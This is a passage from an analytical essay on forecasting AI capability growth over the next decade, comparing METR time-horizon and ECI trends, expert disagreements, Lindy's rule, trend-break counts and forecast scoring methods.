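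Dates for AGI can't be converted this way because they include neither a starting level nor a unit. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies faster growth in AI research, but whether that would raise the average rate over the decade depends on how long the acceleration lasts and how far it spreads. The three courses in the International AI Safety Report do describe growth rates, but only until 2030, and relative to the current pace instead of the last decade's average.

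Economic forecasts are an even less direct measure of how fast people expect AI capability to grow. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) asked five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, about AI and the American economy. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. Someone could hold those views while expecting AI capability to grow at almost any rate.

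### Steady growth or a fork around 2030

The case for steady growth is that AI capability has improved at a fairly constant rate even as the methods behind it changed. Companies keep adding computation and researchers, which has roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The industry's best ECI score began rising faster in 2024, but it has shown no clear sign of accelerating again since. On this view, AI's help with research is one more input that keeps growth steady.

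Benjamin Todd thinks the current trend will probably not continue unchanged beyond about 2030. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025, he named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. He expected all four to keep working through 2028. But they depend on rapid growth in computing power and the research workforce, which he expected to reach limits around 2030. He thought that by then either AI would be good enough to do much of the research itself or progress would slow markedly. In October 2026 Todd judged that the four drivers had kept working so far and that his predictions for the end of 2026 had been too low.

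Todd allowed for outcomes between his two, and they look quite likely. Growth in spending could slow from 77% a year to 30% without stopping, and AI could speed up research somewhat without setting off an explosion. Even the slower of his two outcomes could bring as much progress as the last decade. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year until the end of 2029, it will gain 60 points, and would then have to rise by only about 5 points a year to match the previous decade's estimated gain of about 92.

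### The doubters

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Asked what was holding agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). He compares the problem with self-driving cars, where each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, also had a longer timeline, predicting that superhuman coding would take about three times as long as its co-authors expected.

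That comparison still allows for exponential growth. When errors are independent, each extra nine of reliability makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so a constant amount of work per nine makes task length grow exponentially. Karpathy can therefore think that AI has further to go without believing that growth is slowing. His date of about 2035 still falls within the coming decade.

Gary Marcus expects AGI to take longer. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had pushed back his own dates, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He added that Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo again expected the decisive acceleration in 2027. Marcus can no longer cite him in support, but this doesn't refute Marcus's own prediction,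 which has more than two years left to run.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works well enough to plan in it. If he is right, scores in mathematics and programming could keep rising without bringing human-level AI much closer. Its arrival would then depend on when someone finds a better method, which forecasters can't predict from the existing trend.

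Many of these people have something to gain from being believed. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market debut when it invited METR in. The Indian Express reports OpenAI's plan to have an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target as well as a forecast. Marcus calls scenarios like *AI 2027* practically marketing materials for such companies. But LeCun's company is built on the alternative he recommends, and Marcus's readers expect scepticism. People who join AI safety groups also tend to have expected fast progress before joining.

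None of this shows who is wrong. Todd found that company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress than occurred, so a reader who ignored their forecasts because of their motives would have predicted those 18 months less accurately. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and considered none especially reliable, although all five had moved their predicted dates earlier.

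### What would change their minds

Forecasters disagree partly about how soon AI will automate everything else once it has automated AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen quickly, while experts who put AGI in 2050 must think either that automating AI research is far off or that the rest will follow slowly. Suppose an AI company hands all its research to AI in 2027 or 2028. If AI took over most office work within a year, the experts would have to bring their dates forward by decades. If AI still couldn't run an ordinary accounts department three years after the handover, the project would be wrong about how quickly the rest follows.

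Forecasters also disagree about whether benchmark gains carry over to unstructured work. Naam believes they carry over less and less, and wants forecasters to use records of real use instead of theoretical curves. He estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's real research tasks. A rise to several hours by the end of 2027 would count strongly against his view. If that horizon were still under an hour when benchmark horizons had passed 100 hours, people who extend METR's chart would have to explain the gap. Benchmarks can also miss progress. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has observed that AI's mathematics scores aren't rising much faster than before, even as AI helps to settle problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades.

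The strength of the research feedback is harder to observe, because a jump in scores can also come from catching up with rivals or training an unusually large model. When Anthropic's scores jumped in early 2026, Todd doubted that more productive researchers were the cause.

METR has since attributed most of the later acceleration to AI, but another year of scores would be a better test. People who expect steady growth should change their minds if Anthropic's pace rises to three or four times its old rate without a matching rise in computation. The AI Futures Project should change its mind if the pace falls back towards the old rate while AI does a growing share of the research.

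Finally, forecasters disagree about when shortages of money, chips and electricity will begin to constrain AI development. Analysts already expect growth in spending to slow in 2027, though growth in computing power may not slow until later. If the ECI still rose by 15 points a year in the first two or three years after growth in computing power fell to half its recent rate, Todd's slower outcome would look much less likely, because better algorithms would be making up for the shortfall. If the ECI rose by only 7 or 8 points a year, forecasters who extend the recent trend to 2036 would have to lower their estimates.

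## How should past trend breaks enter a ten-year forecast?

A forecaster who extends one growth rate to 2036 assumes that the rate won't change, but on most measures AI's growth rate has already changed at least once since 2019. The forecaster can instead describe several paths, some with a change of rate, and give each a probability. This requires choosing a measure, fitting growth rates over several periods, testing the fits on later data, and estimating how often the trend breaks.

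### How much the growth rate matters

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The table shows how long a 16-hour horizon would become after ten years at different doubling times, counting 2,000 hours as one work-year. Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling times for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and Faisal reports the last two.

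| Doubling time | Period | Doublings in ten years | Time horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's long-run trend since 2019 | 17.1 | 1,160 work-years |
| 185 days | 2024 | 19.7 | 7,000 work-years |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 27.1 | 1.1 million work-years |
| 4 months | METR's chart before its November 2026 update | 30 | 8.6 million work-years |
| 3.6 months | The chart after the update | 33.3 | 87 million work-years |

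Ten-year forecasts that assume doubling times of seven months and four months differ about 7,400-fold. Even shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 multiplies the result by ten. But the seven-month and four-month forecasts differ only 2.4-fold after one year and about 14-fold after three. The forecast interval has to widen in the same way as the forecast extends further ahead.

The starting level matters much less. Even the wide interval that Lee notes for Claude Opus 4.6 spans only a factor of 13, and the horizon grows that much in 15 months if it doubles every four months.

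Even the smallest figure in the table is far beyond any task METR has used to test its measure. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, and added much longer ones in November. No single person could finish a task of 1,160 work-years, so METR couldn't time anyone doing it. At that range, the forecast is a count of doublings expressed in work-years.

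### Choosing a measure and a period

Forecasting the average growth rate over the decade is therefore safer than forecasting the final level. The ECI suits this because its frontier score has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year since 2024. Naam passes on a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months, so the two measures currently imply about the same pace.

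Records of real work are a useful check on trends. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. A fixed set of tests avoids this problem, but it stops measuring progress once models pass nearly all of them.

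Naam reports a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI, which is about five doublings. If capability doubles every four months, a constant gap would delay every milestone by 20 months. If the gap is widening, as he believes, the forecast error compounds over the ten years.

The choice of period is harder, because a long period averages over past breaks and a short one contains few models. Greenblatt put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, compared with 135 in 2025. Over ten years, those two rates lead to projections that differ about 800-fold. A forecaster can fit the whole series, the years since the 2024 break and the latest year separately, then use the spread among the three rates to estimate the uncertainty. The latest year's rate is less reliable if it depends on one model. Todd pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview might owe its scores to an unusually large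 increase in training computation, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

### Testing the fits on later data

A forecaster should use a curve only if it accurately predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is a good example to follow. Epoch chose accuracy over six months as its main test in advance, so it couldn't later pick whichever range favoured a particular curve.

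Epoch then checked whether the ranking depended on a few data points. It removed one model at a time, or one block of 10% of the days for daily data, and ranked the curves again after each removal. It counted a curve among the best performers if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. Epoch calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test, but it would reveal a ranking that depends on one exceptional model.

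Epoch's longest test was 12 months. METR extrapolates over a shorter period when a safety judgement depends on the trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over only six months, and still could not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough or a big increase in computation would cause a large break in the trend.

Nobody can test ten-year forecasts on a series less than eight years old. The best substitute is the record of other technologies, where uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for more than half of the expected error in a ten-year forecast.

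### Lindy's rule

Someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can still estimate how long it will last. Lindy's rule holds that something that doesn't wear out with age will probably last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander recommends the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress.

The mathematics requires one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. We are then as likely to be a tenth of the way through as nine-tenths. A trend that is t years old will last at least s more years only if we have arrived in the first t/(t + s) of its life, so

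probability of lasting at least s more years = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts another ten is 7/17, or 41%. The median remaining life is seven years, the same as the trend's current age. Alexander writes that this is how long a process continues "on average", but the mean is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to very long lives.

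The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and calculated a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit. One correct prediction at 50% confidence is very weak evidence for the method, and the intervals are much wider at higher confidence levels. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95% interval runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

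The result also depends on when we say the trend began. The chance of another ten years is 58% if we count from 2012, when AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom, but about 21% if we count from April 2024, when Epoch's faster trend started. AI capability has been improving rapidly since at least 2019, but at its present rate only since 2024. A forecast that extends the present rate to 2036 assumes that rate will last, so 21% is the more relevant figure.

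The formula's assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began to study METR's chart closely because several years of rapid growth had made it famous. Most people hear about a fad near its peak, and if AI is at all similar, its trend has less time left than the formula implies.

Lindy's rule also doesn't account for known limits. A theatre that has been open for 50 years is unlikely to last another 50 if the owner has sold the site to a developer. Similarly, spending on AI chips can't grow by 77% a year until 2036, which is a reason to expect growth in computation to slow, however long the trend has lasted.

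Alexander argues that people who expect AI to stop short of some alarming level should either present a model of why it would, or explain why they don't accept Lindy's rule as the default. That is a fair demand of someone who is sure a plateau is close. But it applies equally to someone who is sure of steady growth, because the rule gives a trend that began in 2019 a 59% chance of ending within ten years. A trend can also end because progress speeds up, as the one before 2024 did.

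### Counting breaks

A second method treats breaks as random events, like accidents on a stretch of road. If the trend has broken n times in t years and breaks arrive independently at a constant average rate, then

probability of no break in the next s years = e^(−n·s/t)

METR's series covers about 7.5 years. One break in that time implies an average of 1.33 breaks per decade and a 26% chance of no break in the next ten years. Two breaks imply a 7% chance of no break.

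We calculated those figures as if we knew the average rate of breaks, but we can only estimate it. After a single break in 7.5 years, a standard 95% interval for the true average runs from one break in about 300 years to one in 16 months. We can account for this uncertainty by averaging over all possible rates. If we start by treating every order of magnitude for the rate as equally likely, the probability of no break in the next s years is (t/(t + s))^n, where n is the number of breaks in the past t years. With one break, this is the same formula as Lindy's rule.

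| Breaks in the past 7.5 years | Chance of none in ten years, if the rate is known | Chance of none in ten years, if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 43% |
| 2 | 7% | 18% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |

The chances rise because the true rate may be much lower than the record suggests, in which case a quiet decade is likely.

Forecasters don't agree on which row applies. Most would count the acceleration of 2024, though Epoch found it on only three of its four measures. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a second break in late 2025, but that may have been one company catching up. OpenAI's figures give little support for a second break across the industry. Progress on OpenAI's own version of the ECI has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. METR found Anthropic's pace up by 90%. Someone could also count the flat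 stretch after GPT-4 as a break, which would make three.

A forecaster needs to define a trend break before counting past ones, because otherwise it is easy to choose a definition that gives a convenient number. The definition might include only changes of at least 50% in the growth rate of the industry's best ECI score that last a year or more. Under that definition, the 2024 change counts and OpenAI's 17% doesn't.

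Even if forecasters agreed on how many trend breaks have occurred, the count wouldn't show whether breaks tend to speed progress up or slow it down. The two most discussed breaks both sped it up, but two cases are far too few to establish a tendency, and the breaks in aircraft speed and computer chip speed slowed progress.

### Weighting the paths

The simplest approach is to give each scenario equal weight. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten assumes that AI is equally likely to progress slower than trend, on trend or faster, and derives a 66% chance of AGI within five to ten years because two of the three scenarios lead to AGI in that time. This calculation has the advantage of being easy to criticise, since anyone who disagrees can point to the weight they would change.

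The number of past breaks gives a less arbitrary starting point. With one past break and an uncertain rate, the chance of no break is about 40%. The other 60% is split into 30% for a faster path and 30% for a slower one, because the count doesn't indicate a break's direction. For simplicity, suppose there is at most one break, equally likely at any time in the decade, and the ECI rises by 15 points a year until then.

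The next decade's gain would then fall short of the last decade's estimated gain of about 92 points only if a break slowed growth early enough and sharply enough.

| Points a year after a slowdown | The gain falls short if the slowdown comes within | Share of slower paths that fall short | Overall chance of beating the last decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.3 years | 23% | 93% |
| 3.75 | 4.8 years | 48% | 85% |
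| 0 | 6.1 years | 61% | 82% |

The same weights give only a 30% chance that progress will be faster at the end of the decade than it is now. A forecaster who reports only one of these figures would badly mislead readers about the forecast.

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and leave out everything known about AI itself. They also rely on the 92-point figure, which was estimated rather than measured, and assume only one break. Two slowdowns in a decade would make it easier to fall short.

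A forecast that includes several growth paths should combine their probabilities, not the levels they reach. Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours and is equally likely to double every 14, 7 or 4 months. After ten years it would be 3, 1,160 or 8.6 million work-years, respectively. The average is 2.9 million work-years, about 2,500 times the middle path, and it comes almost entirely from the fastest one. Raising the slowest path from 3 work-years to 30 would not visibly change the average. The median and the chance of passing a stated level are much more informative than the average.

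### When a causal model deserves more weight

Lindy's rule and the break count are for forecasters who don't know what drives a trend. Alexander prefers a causal model when the process is well understood. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are susceptible can predict when cases will peak without considering how long they have been rising.

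AI forecasters understand only part of the process they are forecasting. They know how much data centres cost and how long they take to build. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data, and nobody has a full explanation of why more computation makes models better in such a regular way. A causal model therefore deserves most weight for the supply of computation over the next three or four years, because companies have already ordered much of the equipment. It deserves less weight for the arrival of new methods, and less still for the 2030s, when methods and budgets are unknown.

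One wrong estimate of algorithmic progress moved the Bio Anchors forecast by about a decade, so forecasters shouldn't trust a model just because it is detailed. Simple extrapolation also depends on a single number, the growth rate, but forecasters can check it against new data every few months. They should test causal models the same way, and replace a straight-line extrapolation with a causal model only after the model has predicted later results more accurately.

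Causal evidence is most useful for predicting whether the next break will be a speedup or a slowdown, which a count of past breaks can't show. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, progress should slow when the growth of those inputs slows, but if AI itself is the main cause, as METR judged, progress could keep speeding up.

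In the worked example, a forecaster persuaded by the spending argument might put 45% on a slower path and 15% on a faster one. If a slowdown cuts progress to 3.75 points a year, the chance of a larger gain than last decade's falls from 85% to 78%, and the chance of ending the decade at a higher rate falls from 30% to 15%. A forecaster persuaded by METR might reverse the weights, which raises those chances to 93% and 45%. The causal dispute therefore affects the odds of acceleration far more than the odds of a larger gain.

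### Updating and scoring the forecast

A ten-year forecast needs predictions for the years in between, so that forecasters can test their method before 2036. Greenblatt's August 2025 post is a good example of an update recorded with its date. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. When GPT-5 fell well short of that, he recorded the doubling times he saw and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but not much more.

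A forecast has to be precise enough to check. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox extended the seven-month trend and predicted that AI would manage tasks lasting a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that trend reaches a 40-hour working week in early 2027 and a 168-hour calendar week in spring 2028. If Fox meant a working week, GPT-6 Astra may have got there in 2026, well ahead of the forecast, but if he meant a calendar week, it is too early to judge.

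Vague probabilities cause the same trouble. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people. Readers could take that to mean 5% or 40%, and no outcome could show whether he was well calibrated.

The Brier score is a common way to score numerical forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, because one good score may be luck. Ten questions about the same language models provide much less evidence than ten independent questions, because their outcomes are related.

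Forecasters should also write down in advance what would make them change the weights. Zvi asked people who revised their dates after METR's assessment whether they were really that sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Forecasters could, for example, commit to moving a stated amount of weight to the faster path if the industry's best ECI score rises by more than 20 points in a year. Such a rule makes it harder to overreact to a dramatic report or to explain away a dull one.

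The best evidence on which habits improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in a tournament for the American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in skills such as using base rates and averaging estimates improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with no training. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than people who made rare, large changes. Training was assigned at random, but the finding about small steps may partly reflect the kind of person who updates that way. Most of the tournament's questions concerned world politics and closed within a year, so the results are better evidence for how to handle the yearly predictions than for how to choose the ten-year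 weights.
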